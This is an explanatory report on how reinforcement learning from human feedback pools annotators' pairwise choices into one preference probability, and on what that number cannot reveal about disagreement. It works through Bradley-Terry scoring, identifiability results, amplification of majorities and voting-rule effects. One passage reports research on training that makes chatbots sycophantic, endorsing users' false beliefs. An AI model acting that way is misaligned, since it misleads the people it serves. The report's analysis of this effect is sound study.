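# What a single preference probability leaves out about conflicts of value

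## How people's choices become one probability

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its output. It became widely known through ChatGPT, and developers still use it to help turn a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word-fragment, into an assistant that answers questions. In the first and largest stage of training, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of skill from huge quantities of text. After that stage, it will often continue from a question as if completing a web page. So developers next train it on examples of good answers, and then on people's preferences between answers.

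In mathematics and much of programming, a computer can check whether an answer is right, so developers can reward correctness directly. Preference training covers what no program can check. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as largely a matter of style and of "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". It also covers personal advice. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to tell a frail parent about a terminal diagnosis. Answer A urges candour, while answer B urges gentle silence. The developer shows both to 100 annotators (people who compare or rate a model's answers for training or evaluation), and 60 choose A.

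### Comparing two answers

Asking which of two answers is better is called pairwise comparison. It is attractive mainly because most annotators can read two replies to the question about the parent and pick one, even though few could write an ideal reply themselves. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give this as a main reason for collecting comparisons once well-written example answers run short.

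The approach predates chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs by showing people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asking which looked better. In some of these tasks, people found comparing clips easier than giving a numerical score. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and a whole experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time, with feedback on less than 1% of what the system did.

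Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the procedure to InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Ranking saves effort because an ordering of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and an ordering of nine gives 36. Contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

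The forms vary in how much they let an annotator express, and developers can discard much of that detail before training. Lambert describes a five-point scale running from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. The early Anthropic project that used eight points reduced each answer to "A" or "B" before training. The 2017 video experiments had buttons for "equally good" and "unable to compare". Christiano and colleagues counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and discarded the "unable to compare" responses.

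### Pooling the choices

If 60 of 100 annotators choose answer A over answer B, the preference probability of A is 0.6. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines this probability as the chance that a random annotator from the population prefers one answer to the other. Most of the training methods it surveys use only these probabilities as information about what people want.

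Hardly any real dataset has 100 judgements on one pair. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by a single contractor "for cost reasons". With data like this, the developer fits a probability such as 0.6 by training a model on thousands of single choices about different pairs and using its estimate for this one. Fitted and counted probabilities play the same role in what follows, although a fitted one is less directly based on what any particular person chose.

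Combining people's choices into one probability usually discards the annotators' identities and the margin of each vote. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) points out that developers combine the data anonymously, so an annotator's identity affects the choice but is not available to the model that learns from it. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair and keep only the winner, so a 60–40 result looks the same as a 95–5 one. Both practices make sense if annotators are interchangeable and all measure the same quantity, some with a little error.

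The pooled figure also depends on who chose. A developer who recruits evaluators in a country where doctors routinely tell patients everything may get 80 votes for candour, and one who recruits elsewhere may get 30. More generally, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), in its chapter on preferences, describes the result of pooling many evaluators' comparisons as a single score shaped by the sampling, the labels and the fitting method, not a neutral "human preference".

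### From choices to a score

Annotators cannot judge every answer a model might produce, so developers train a reward model to stand in for them. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer, which predicts words, has been replaced with a small layer that outputs a score.

Choices and scores are different kinds of thing, and something has to connect them. Nearly always it is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

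P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

Equal scores give d = 0 and a probability of one half. As d grows, the probability approaches 1. Solving the formula for d gives the score difference that corresponds to a probability, d = ln(P / (1 − P)). For the diagnosis question, this is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. On the Elo scale, a difference of 0.405 is a modest lead of about 70 points.

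Only the difference between two scores has meaning. Scores of 0.405 and 0 predict the same choices as scores of 10.405 and 10, and Liu and colleagues stress that no amount of pairwise data could distinguish the two cases.

To fit the reward model, developers penalise it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice an annotator made. With 60 votes for A and 40 for B, a reward model that scores the answers equally has an average penalty of 0.693 per vote. One that scores A higher by 2 has an average penalty of 0.927, because it gives a low probability to the 40 votes for B. The lowest possible average is 0.673, which occurs when the score difference d is 0.405 and the predicted probability of A winning is 0.6. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes training as adjusting the reward model's win probabilities until they match the win rates in the human data.

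With majority voting, the developer replaces the 60–40 split with "A wins" before training. With no votes for B left in the data, the reward model's penalty on this pair keeps shrinking as A's score rises further above B's. Only the other pairs in the data and the length of training restrict how large the gap gets.

The last step is to train the language model to write answers that score well, with a second penalty to keep it from straying too far from where it started. This training can turn a small difference in score into a strong preference. In the idealised version that Halpern and colleagues set out, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e raised to the score difference times a strength setting. If a model starts out equally likely to recommend candour or silence, it will recommend candour 60% of the time after training at a strength of 1, in line with the annotators, and 98%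 of the time at a strength of 10. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but the most popular such method, direct preference optimization, still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, as Raheja and Pochhi explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026).

### What could lie behind the 60

Under the Bradley-Terry model, all answers sit on one scale of quality, and people sometimes choose the lower-scoring answer because human choice is noisy. The closer the two scores are, the closer the choice is to a coin toss. Noise is one possible explanation for the 40 people who chose silence. At least four different situations would have produced the same count.

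- In a mild consensus, all 100 annotators lean slightly towards candour, the way a group of friends might slightly prefer one of two cafés. Each would pick A about six times in ten, and somebody who picked B today could easily pick A next week.
- In a split population, 60 people are certain that a patient has a right to know, and 40 are just as certain that a family should shield a dying parent. Asked again next week, every one of them would answer as before.
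- A conflict between criteria happens inside one person. A nurse who has watched many families go through this may think that honesty speaks strongly for A and kindness speaks strongly for B. If all 100 annotators are torn in this way, 60 of them happened to come down on the side of honesty.
- A forced guess is a choice recorded from someone who has no preference or cannot choose, because the form allowed nothing else. Perhaps 20 people really favour A and the other 80 would have left the question blank. They press a button at random, half of them hit A, and the total is 60.

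Real data will mix these cases, and they overlap. A nurse who is too torn to settle on either answer but has to click one is also making a forced guess. A form with two buttons doesn't record whether someone finds the answers equally good or finds each compelling for its own reasons. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) makes this point about individuals. Even a rule that imitates a person's forced choices as well as possible can fail to distinguish where that person was indifferent from where they were conflicted.

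*Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that pairwise comparisons cannot separate structural disagreement in a population from noise. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a precise version of this result for anonymous two-way choices, including cases with hidden ties and refusals.

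### Why developers settle for one number

Using a single number can still be a reasonable choice, because preference data is expensive. Lambert gives about $500,000 as the price of a smaller contract with a data vendor, delivered in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, with part of the early batches likely to be discarded. On a fixed budget, asking five people about each pair instead of one means covering a fifth as many pairs. A developer who wants the reward model to work on topics as different as cookery, tax law and bereavement has good reason to pay for more pairs rather than more opinions on each.

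Reinforcement learning also needs a quantity to raise, and a single score provides one. A record that 60 people favour candour and 40 favour silence, with reasons attached, can't guide training until somebody decides how to weigh the two groups. The score for a whole answer also has to guide adjustments to every word fragment in it. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025), which proposes better ways of choosing which pairs to show people, keeps the Bradley-Terry model for that reason and calls it "a principled and widely applicable way" to turn comparisons into scores.

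Averaging does remove real mistakes. In an example Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public collection of people's feedback on language models, someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. Another correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. An annotator who prefers the first answer is in a hurry or out of date, and should be outvoted. If each annotator gets such a question right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of five gets it right 94% of the time. Errors that most annotators share aren't independent, and averaging won't remove them. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that annotators may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong.

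The method worked well enough to become standard. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. For the largest InstructGPT model, reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Reward models trained on four groups of contractors also predicted the choices of a fifth group 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the contractors they had learned from, which is close to the rate at which two contractors agree. Much of what the reward models learned was therefore common to the whole team, but the team was narrow, consisting mostly of English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

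Halpern and colleagues also say that the method's successes have come on tasks where evaluators largely agree. Ouyang's team acknowledged that where people disagree, aligning a model to the average annotator may not be desirable, and that labelling examples several times could help to find those cases.

Using one number is therefore reasonable, but it has a drawback that somebody ought to measure. Pooling treats the 40 people who chose gentle silence the same way as a person who thinks Zuma is still president. How much harm this does depends on how many pairs in a dataset resemble the question about the parent more than the question about South Africa. A developer who has kept only the pooled choices cannot count those pairs.

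## What a 60 per cent preference cannot tell you

Saravanan and colleagues prove that if 100 annotators leave it unclear why a question came out 60–40, asking 100,000 would not help, as long as the votes are anonymous and the form has only two buttons. They also work out exactly how much such votes leave undetermined.

### A model with three responses

The proof uses a simple model of how people respond to one question, meaning a prompt with a fixed pair of answers. Each annotator has a stable type, which is everything about the person that affects the response and doesn't change between occasions, including their values, habits of style and way of reading the instructions. On each occasion, the annotator's real response is "A", "B" or neither. "Neither" covers ties, refusals, indecision and pairs the person finds impossible to compare.

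Each response is drawn at random, with probabilities set by the type. For example, an annotator might respond A 50% of the time, B 20% of the time and neither 30% of the time. Two numbers fully describe these probabilities. The undecided rate, a, is 0.3. The lean, m, is the probability of A minus the probability of B, which is also 0.3 here. The lean runs from −1 (always B) to 1 (always A). Its size cannot exceed 1 − a, because someone who is undecided 30% of the time gives a definite response only 70% of the time.

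Averaging over people gives the quantities that describe a whole population:

- The net lean, μ, is the average of everybody's m.
- Stable disagreement, τ, is the variance of m: the average squared distance between a person's lean and the net lean. It is 0 if everyone has the same lean, and 1 if half the population always chooses A and the other half always chooses B.
- The undecided share, α, is the average of everybody's a.

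Votes can vary even when annotators have no stable disagreement. If every annotator chooses A six times in ten, their leans are identical, so τ is 0.

In the model, an undecided annotator using a two-button form chooses by tossing a fair coin. The tosses cancel out on average, so the chance of a vote for A is (1 + μ)/2. A preference probability of 0.6 therefore means μ = 0.2, whatever τ and α are.

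### How much the votes leave open

Anonymous forced choices fix μ. For the other two quantities, which can't be negative, they establish only upper limits:

α ≤ 1 − |μ|

τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination of α and τ within these limits occurs in some possible population, and that all these populations produce the same votes. When μ is 0.2, the undecided share can be anything from 0 to 0.8, and stable disagreement anything from 0 to 0.96 − α.

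Both limits come from the cap on each person's lean. The size of m is at most 1 − a for everybody, so the size of the average lean is at most 1 − α, which is the first limit. For the second, m lies between −1 and 1, so m² is no larger than the size of m and is also at most 1 − a. The average of m² is therefore at most 1 − α. This average equals μ² + τ, because a variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so μ² + τ ≤ 1 − α.

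The rest of the proof builds a population for every point inside the limits. For example, when μ = 0.2 and α = 0.3, one possible population consists of identical people who each respond A 45% of the time, B 25% of the time and neither 30% of the time, so τ is 0. In another, 45% of people always respond A, 25% always respond B and 30% never have a preference, so τ is 0.66, the most that the second limit allows. Mixing the two populations in different proportions gives every τ in between, such as 0.33 for equal parts. On a two-button form, A gets 60% of the votes in all of these populations, made up of 45% real votes and half of the undecided 30%.

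A lopsided vote restricts α and τ more than a close one does. At 95–5, μ is 0.9, so at most a tenth of responses can be undecided and τ can't exceed 0.19. At 50–50, the only restriction is that α and τ can't add up to more than 1. The population could be evenly split between two firm camps, or nobody could have any preference. A 60–40 result is close to the 50–50 case.

### Why a larger sample does not help

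Suppose a test classifies a set of anonymous votes as either "mild consensus" or "split population", and wrongly returns "split" 30% of the time when the truth is mild consensus. A split population with the same μ produces every possible set of votes with the same probability, so the test also returns "split" 30% of the time there and is wrong the other 70%. The two error rates add up to 1 for any such test, so the larger one is always at least 50%, the rate that tossing a coin would give.

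This argument holds for any number of votes, but it assumes that each vote comes from a new person drawn from a large population and that nothing links one vote to another. Saravanan and colleagues extend the result to datasets covering many questions, where two populations are indistinguishable if their net leans match on every question.

The researchers also ran a simulation with 512 anonymous votes on each question. Some questions had little stable disagreement and few undecided people, some had a lot of stable disagreement, and others had many undecided people. A rule that used only the anonymous votes sorted the questions into these three kinds about as well as chance. The simulation illustrates the theorem, but it doesn't measure how often real questions are this hard to tell apart, because they gave all three kinds the same net leans.

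Annotators with no preference may not split evenly, as the model's fair coin assumes. They may tend to press the first button or pick the longer answer, and then even the net lean is uncertain. In the worst case for the diagnosis question, 40 people firmly favour silence, nobody favours candour, and the 60 with no preference all press the first button, which is A. The result is 60% for candour, although everyone who had a view wanted silence. Shuffling the order of the answers would remove the bias towards the first button, but it wouldn't stop undecided people from picking the longer answer.

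### Four populations behind the same 60%

With the fair coin restored, the table applies the model to the four explanations of the 60–40 vote on the diagnosis question.

| What lies behind the 60% | μ | τ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild consensus: all 100 people choose A six times in ten | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Split population: 60 people always choose A, 40 always choose B | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Forced guess: 20 people always choose A, 80 have no preference | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
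| Conflict between criteria: all 100 people are torn, and settle on A six times in ten (an inference from the model) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

In the split population, 60 people have a lean of 1, which is 0.8 above the net lean, and 40 have a lean of −1, which is 1.2 below it. The variance is 0.6 × 0.8² + 0.4 × 1.2² = 0.96, the highest possible for a 60–40 vote. With forced guesses, 20 people have a lean of 1, which is 0.8 above the net lean, and 80 have a lean of 0, which is 0.2 below it, so the variance is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16.

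The first three rows differ in τ or α, so a developer who measured both could tell them apart. Asking the same person the same question twice gives an estimate of τ, and adding a "neither" button gives α. Developers need some measurement like this because forced guesses look like any other vote in the data. The position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a spectrum from stable preferences, through weak ones partly created by how the question is asked, to responses with no preference behind them. It also notes that the field has no tools yet for placing a given response on that spectrum.

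The last row is this report's own application of Saravanan, Salla and Kota's definitions to someone like the nurse torn between honesty and kindness. If the nurse always reaches a decision in the end, and chooses A six times in ten, then m is 0.2 and a is 0. A person who finds honesty very slightly preferable and doesn't much care has the same numbers. The model describes how a person's responses vary, and these two people's responses vary in the same way. They differ in the strength of the reasons on each side, which the model leaves out.

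Conflict can also go undetected in the other rows. A nurse who agonises every time but always chooses honesty has a lean of 1, and so does someone who has never seen any case for silence. A nurse who would press "neither" if the form offered it adds to α, as do people who find the two replies equally good. So repeats and a "neither" button, even together, are not enough to detect conflict between criteria. Detecting it requires a label about the criteria themselves, such as separate judgements of which answer is more honest and which is kinder.

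### What the comparisons do contain

We can still learn from anonymous comparisons how often one answer beats another. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from a dataset in which each entry lists a prompt, a winning answer and a losing answer. They show that the preference information in such data is the probability, for each prompt and pair of answers, that one answer beats the other. This holds however the choices came about, whether or not the people choosing had anything like scores in mind.

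A reward model based on the Bradley-Terry formula recovers these probabilities exactly, given enough data, if some set of scores can reproduce them. That requires the odds to multiply. If A beats B at odds of 1.5 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A must beat C at 3 to 1. When the odds don't multiply, training finds the scores whose predictions come closest overall, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, Pukdee and colleagues found that the predicted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the true odds multiplied, and by 6.6 points when they did not.

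A population with firm and differing views can easily break the pattern. Suppose three equal groups rank three answers: the first A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and if the three pairs are equally common in the data, the best fit gives every answer the same score and predicts 50% for each pair.

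A more flexible model could predict all three of those 67% results correctly, but it still couldn't show why any of them came out at 67%, because the data don't record the reason. This limit carries through to the finished chatbot. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), a theoretical analysis of RLHF, shows that when annotators are anonymous, the training data affect the deployed model only through how often each answer won on each question. Under that analysis, mild consensus and a split population lead to the same chatbot if they produce the same win rates on every question.

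### Serving people well on average

Besides the cause of a disagreement, the data also leave out which answers are best for people on average, which may be all a developer wants to know. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, assume that each type of user has its own score for every answer and chooses according to those scores. They prove that without some information about who made which choice, no method can reliably rank the answers by their average score across users. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell had already proved a simpler version, for two answers and two types of user who never choose at random.

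In the diagnosis question, a 60% preference for candour doesn't show whether candour is better on average. If all 100 people score candour 0.405 higher than silence, each chooses it 60% of the time, and candour is better on average by 0.405. Suppose instead that 90 people score candour 0.693 higher, which makes them choose it two thirds of the time, while the other 10 find it appalling and score it 10 lower. The 90 people supply 60 votes for candour and the 10 supply practically none, so the result is again 60–40. But the average score difference is now (90 × 0.693 − 10 × 10)/100, or about −0.38, so silence is better on average. The vote doesn't reflect this because each person has one vote, however strongly they feel. Shirali and colleagues give a similar example, in which 90% of users slightly favour an answer that the other 10% find offensive.

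Their general proof scales up everyone's score differences and adds indifferent people to keep the average the same. If the differences become 100 times larger and the original group becomes 1% of the total, the average score difference stays at 0.405, but 99% of the votes are coin tosses and candour wins only 50.5% of the time. Larger multipliers bring the result arbitrarily close to 50%. A learning method guaranteed to find the better answer from a number of votes that depends only on the average scores would therefore have to succeed on votes that are almost pure noise, whether candour or silence is better. The proof rules out even a method that does slightly better than guessing in every case.

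The variance of these score differences across users is closely related to τ, but measured in scores instead of choices. Nearly all practical training methods, including those for reward models, minimise a total penalty over the data. With anonymous data, that penalty depends on the population only through the preference probabilities, however it is designed. Shirali and colleagues therefore conclude that no such method can estimate the variance correctly in general from anonymous data, even an unlimited amount. Estimating it becomes possible once the data record which pairs of choices came from the same person.

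These two results depend on more assumptions than the theorem about μ, τ and α. They assume that people have scores for answers and that these scores can be averaged across people. Shirali and colleagues accept that it is sometimes doubtful whether such scores exist, and that how to combine them is a social question as well as a technical one. Saravanan, Salla and Kota need only the probabilities of the three responses. Someone who rejects the idea of an average score can therefore disregard the finding that it cannot be learned, but still has to deal with the missing τ and α.

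### When assumptions fill the gap

These impossibility results all allow people's preferences to form almost any pattern. A developer who assumes more about those preferences can sometimes learn more from anonymous votes. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a population of two groups, each of which follows its own Bradley-Terry model over the same items. With at least five items, the preference probabilities for all the pairs almost always determine both groups' scores and their relative sizes.

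Counting equations and unknowns makes this plausible. Five answers form ten pairs, and the known probability for each pair gives one equation. There are nine unknowns: four score differences for each of the two groups, and the share of people in the first group. With four answers there would be only six equations for seven unknowns. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a single solution, and the proof needed algebraic geometry.

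This is compatible with the theorem of Saravanan, Salla and Kota. The same ten probabilities could also come from identical people who each choose between every pair with those probabilities. Zhang and colleagues exclude that possibility by assuming two groups that each follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Anonymous votes could contradict this assumption if no two such groups fitted the ten probabilities, but they could never confirm it.

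The result also assumes that the ten probabilities are known exactly, whereas a typical preference dataset has only one or a few votes on most pairs. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, call mixtures of this kind "notoriously difficult to analyze". Developers are nevertheless trying related ideas. The method in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) uses anonymous feedback from a crowd to learn a set of preference directions that people share to different degrees. Such methods may work well where the structure they assume is roughly right. To check this, a developer needs at least a small sample in which each person's votes can be linked.

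### Stable disagreement without a difference of values

Even if we knew τ, we would still not know what people disagree about. Suppose a developer has measured it for the diagnosis question and found 0.96, so that 60 people always choose candour and 40 always choose silence. The two groups may hold opposite views about what a family owes a dying parent, or they may have understood the task differently. Perhaps the 60 thought they should pick the sounder ethical advice, while the 40 thought they should pick the reply that would most comfort a worried user. In that case, all 100 might agree once told which was meant.

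Both cases have the same τ, because a stable type includes a person's reading of the task as well as their values. Saravanan and colleagues state that their measure cannot distinguish a real plurality of values from lasting differences in how people read the task. Clearer instructions should remove most of the split if the instructions caused it, but if people disagree about dying parents, rewording the form will leave the split at 60 to 40.

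## Why the cause changes what a model should do

The four explanations of the 60–40 vote call for different behaviour from the chatbot, so the differences between them matter to a developer. Suppose the developer somehow knows which kind of population judged the two answers to the diagnosis question.

### What each population calls for

When the split reflects a mild consensus, the chatbot should recommend candour. The 40 votes for silence are ordinary variation, so no separate group of users wants the chatbot to recommend silence. Averaging the votes removes that variation and keeps the mild preference for candour.

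In a split population, 40% of users would consider that advice wrong. According to Halpern and colleagues, a system can respond to firm disagreement by showing more than one answer, writing a statement that both sides accept, following a preference the user has stated, or varying its answers in proportion to the population. Here the chatbot might explain that families differ on this and describe what each practice involves. A drawback of adapting to the user is that people who only get answers that match their own views see less of other people's. Shirali and colleagues add that one answer for everybody may be better where a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

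When the conflict is between criteria, adapting to the user achieves little, because the user is probably as torn as the annotators were. It is more useful to explain the trade-off. For example, the reply could say that telling the parent respects their right to know and gives them time to say goodbye, while silence may spare them weeks of fear. Varying the answers in proportion to the vote would be a poor response, because someone who feels both considerations needs help weighing them, and a randomly chosen recommendation doesn't provide that help.

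If 80 people guessed because they were forced to choose, the right response depends on why they had no preference. If they found the replies equally good, the candid reply pleases the other 20 and is no worse for the 80. But if they couldn't choose because the user never mentioned whether the parent wants to know, the chatbot should ask.

### How 60–40 becomes 98–2

Standard training treats all four populations alike. Researchers usually describe its strength setting by the inverse, β, which is the weight of the penalty for straying from the starting point. The 60–40 vote gives a score difference of 0.405, so with β = 0.1 training ideally multiplies the odds of candour over silence by

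e^(0.405/0.1) = 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58.

That is how a model that started out equally likely to give either answer comes to recommend candour 98% of the time.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves this result for any vote share and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, an 80–20 vote becomes a 99.9999% probability for the majority answer. At 0.01, even a 60–40 vote becomes odds of about 400 quadrillion to one.

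The result also depends on where the model starts. If the model originally recommended candour 10% of the time, the same training at β = 0.1 would raise that to about 87%. A model that almost never gives one of the answers before training will almost never give it afterwards, whatever annotators prefer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this extreme case "preference collapse" and reports finding it in experiments with two small language models.

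When a 60–40 split reflects a mild consensus, it is better for the model to favor the majority answer 98–2. Slocum and colleagues point out that exaggerating the majority works like a majority vote when the variation comes from random error. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the public preference dataset they used, and researchers attribute much of that to noise. But the same training can also remove harmless variation that is worth keeping. For example, it can make a model nearly always use one of two synonyms when people don't mind which it uses.

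In a split population, the same arithmetic nearly eliminates the view of 40 people. It can also amplify a habit nobody would defend. If undecided annotators tend to click on the more agreeable reply, the reward model learns to score agreement a little higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how training then makes a chatbot more likely to endorse a user's false beliefs. The bias comes from the preference data, and training increases it whenever agreeable replies are overrepresented among high-scoring replies.

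Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two parts, one that keeps the model near its starting point and one that rewards variety. When the variety weight is 1 and the starting probabilities are equal, the model's answers match the 60–40 vote. In their experiments, models did best between standard training and this proportional setting, and the researchers suggest that noise in the data may be one reason. A single setting for the whole dataset has to be a compromise, because the model should exaggerate the majority when the vote reflects a mild consensus but not when it reflects a split population.

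### Training as a voting rule

When a prompt has three or more answers, training also has to rank them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that fitting the Bradley-Terry model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of votes it wins against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

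The proof is based on how small changes to one answer's score during training affect the total penalty. Raising the score reduces the penalty when the answer's predicted win rate is below its actual one, and lowering it reduces the penalty when the prediction is too high. At the best fit, therefore, every answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual average. Predicted win rates rise with score, so the answer with the highest score also has the highest actual win rate.

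The theorem applies to any "hidden context", which means anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. That includes who the annotator was and which criterion they had in mind.

The choice of rule for ranking answers hardly matters when there is a mild consensus. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count and average score give the same order if people's deviations from the average score are random and follow the same pattern for every answer. The two orders can differ when some answers divide people more than others do.

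Their example is a company that trains a chatbot to help school students apply to college. It asks its customers, most of them from high-income families, whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most say no, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, which greatly harms the students who need the money. Suppose that 80% of users each lose 1 unit of value from seeing the information and the other 20% each gain 50. Mentioning the grant is then worth 9.2 per user on average, but 80% of users prefer answers without it. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to mention the grant or omit it, then after training with β = 0.1 it mentions the grant about once in a million answers.

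Borda count agrees with majority rule when there are only two answers, but adding a third can make them disagree. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. From best to worst, two people rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Counting the comparisons each colour wins gives 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green, so red wins even though three of the five people put blue first.

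If every pair is equally common, a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these votes predicts that red will beat blue 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. Red's score is too high because red beats green 5–0, while blue beats green only 3–2. With equal starting odds and β = 0.1, a model trained on these scores would answer "red" about 95% of the time.

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which people differ in how much they care. Three equally large types of user score summaries of different lengths:

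| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 |

A medium summary has the lowest average score but the highest Borda count. Types A and C prefer it to a short summary, and types B and C prefer it to a long one. If everyone always chooses the summary they score higher, medium wins each comparison two to one, and training at β = 0.1 from equal odds produces medium summaries 99.8% of the time. If people choose with Bradley-Terry noise, as Shirali and colleagues assume, medium wins each comparison with 50.3% of the votes, and the same training produces it only 36% of the time. So the damage depends on how consistently people choose the summary they score higher, which a pooled percentage doesn't record.

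Real training also departs from the theorem in other ways. A reward model's parameters affect many answers at once, so it can't score each answer independently, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this restriction can reverse a unanimous preference. But *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that training follows majority preferences if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Most of OpenAI's InstructGPT comparisons had only one label, so the colour example shows what can go wrong but not how often.

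### When the choice of alternatives decides the winner

If we remove green from the colour example, blue beats red by three votes to two, so the winner changes even though nobody has changed their mind about red or blue. In preference training, the alternatives are whatever answers a language model happened to generate for the annotators to compare.

Even how often an alternative appears in the sample can decide which answer ranks first. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally large types of user and three answers. The first type scores the answers 6, 1 and 4, and the second scores them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average score. It also has the highest Borda count when the third answer makes up 2% of the sample and the other two share the rest equally. When the third answer's share rises to 4%, the first answer has the highest count. The first two answers are almost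 tied when compared directly, but against the third answer the first wins 57% of the votes and the second wins 52%, so a few more of those comparisons put the first ahead. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not correct this.

To test whether the effect occurs outside invented cases, they estimated scores for 1,519 questions in 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top option for 136. The options were survey answers, and their scores were estimated for whole groups of respondents, so the proportion for chatbot answers may be quite different.

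Language models make the problem worse by generating many paraphrases of the same answer, each of which counts as a separate alternative. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) tests such weighting on a single request, "Describe Paris", with a language model in place of annotators, and reports that the weighted method did better than the standard one in this case. The developer still has to decide what counts as a close neighbour.

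### How much a rule needs to know

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and what information that requires. Kenneth Arrow considered rules that use only rankings. He proved in 1950 that with three or more options, no such rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective one while meeting three conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, no one person dictates the result, and the collective ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. Economists call the last condition independence of irrelevant alternatives. Borda count violates it, as the removal of green showed.

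In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) argues that the condition is too strict because it prevents a rule from considering how strongly people feel. In the colour example, the two people whose first choice is red rank green between red and blue, while the three whose first choice is blue rank red directly after it. Maskin proves that people who rank a third option between two others have, on average, a stronger preference between those two, provided that we have no advance reason to treat the options differently. On this reading, red wins because the two people who prefer it probably mind getting blue more than the other three mind getting red.

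The argument is harder to apply to language models. Adding ten paraphrases of "green" to the options would make the gap between red and blue look very wide for those two people without changing how anyone feels. We would also have a reason to treat the options differently, since we would know that ten of them were nearly the same.

A developer could instead ask people directly how strongly they feel. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds if each person's strengths are on a private scale. In the earlier example, 90 people scored candour 0.693 higher than silence and 10 people scored it 10 lower, so silence had the better average. If we divide the ten people's scores by 20, their preferences keep the same order and proportions, but candour wins by an average of 0.57. Neither version is more correct unless we can compare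 one person's units with another's.

If we can compare differences in well-being across people, we can meaningfully add up their gains and losses. Identifying the worst-off person also requires comparing levels of well-being, meaning how well off each person is under a given answer.

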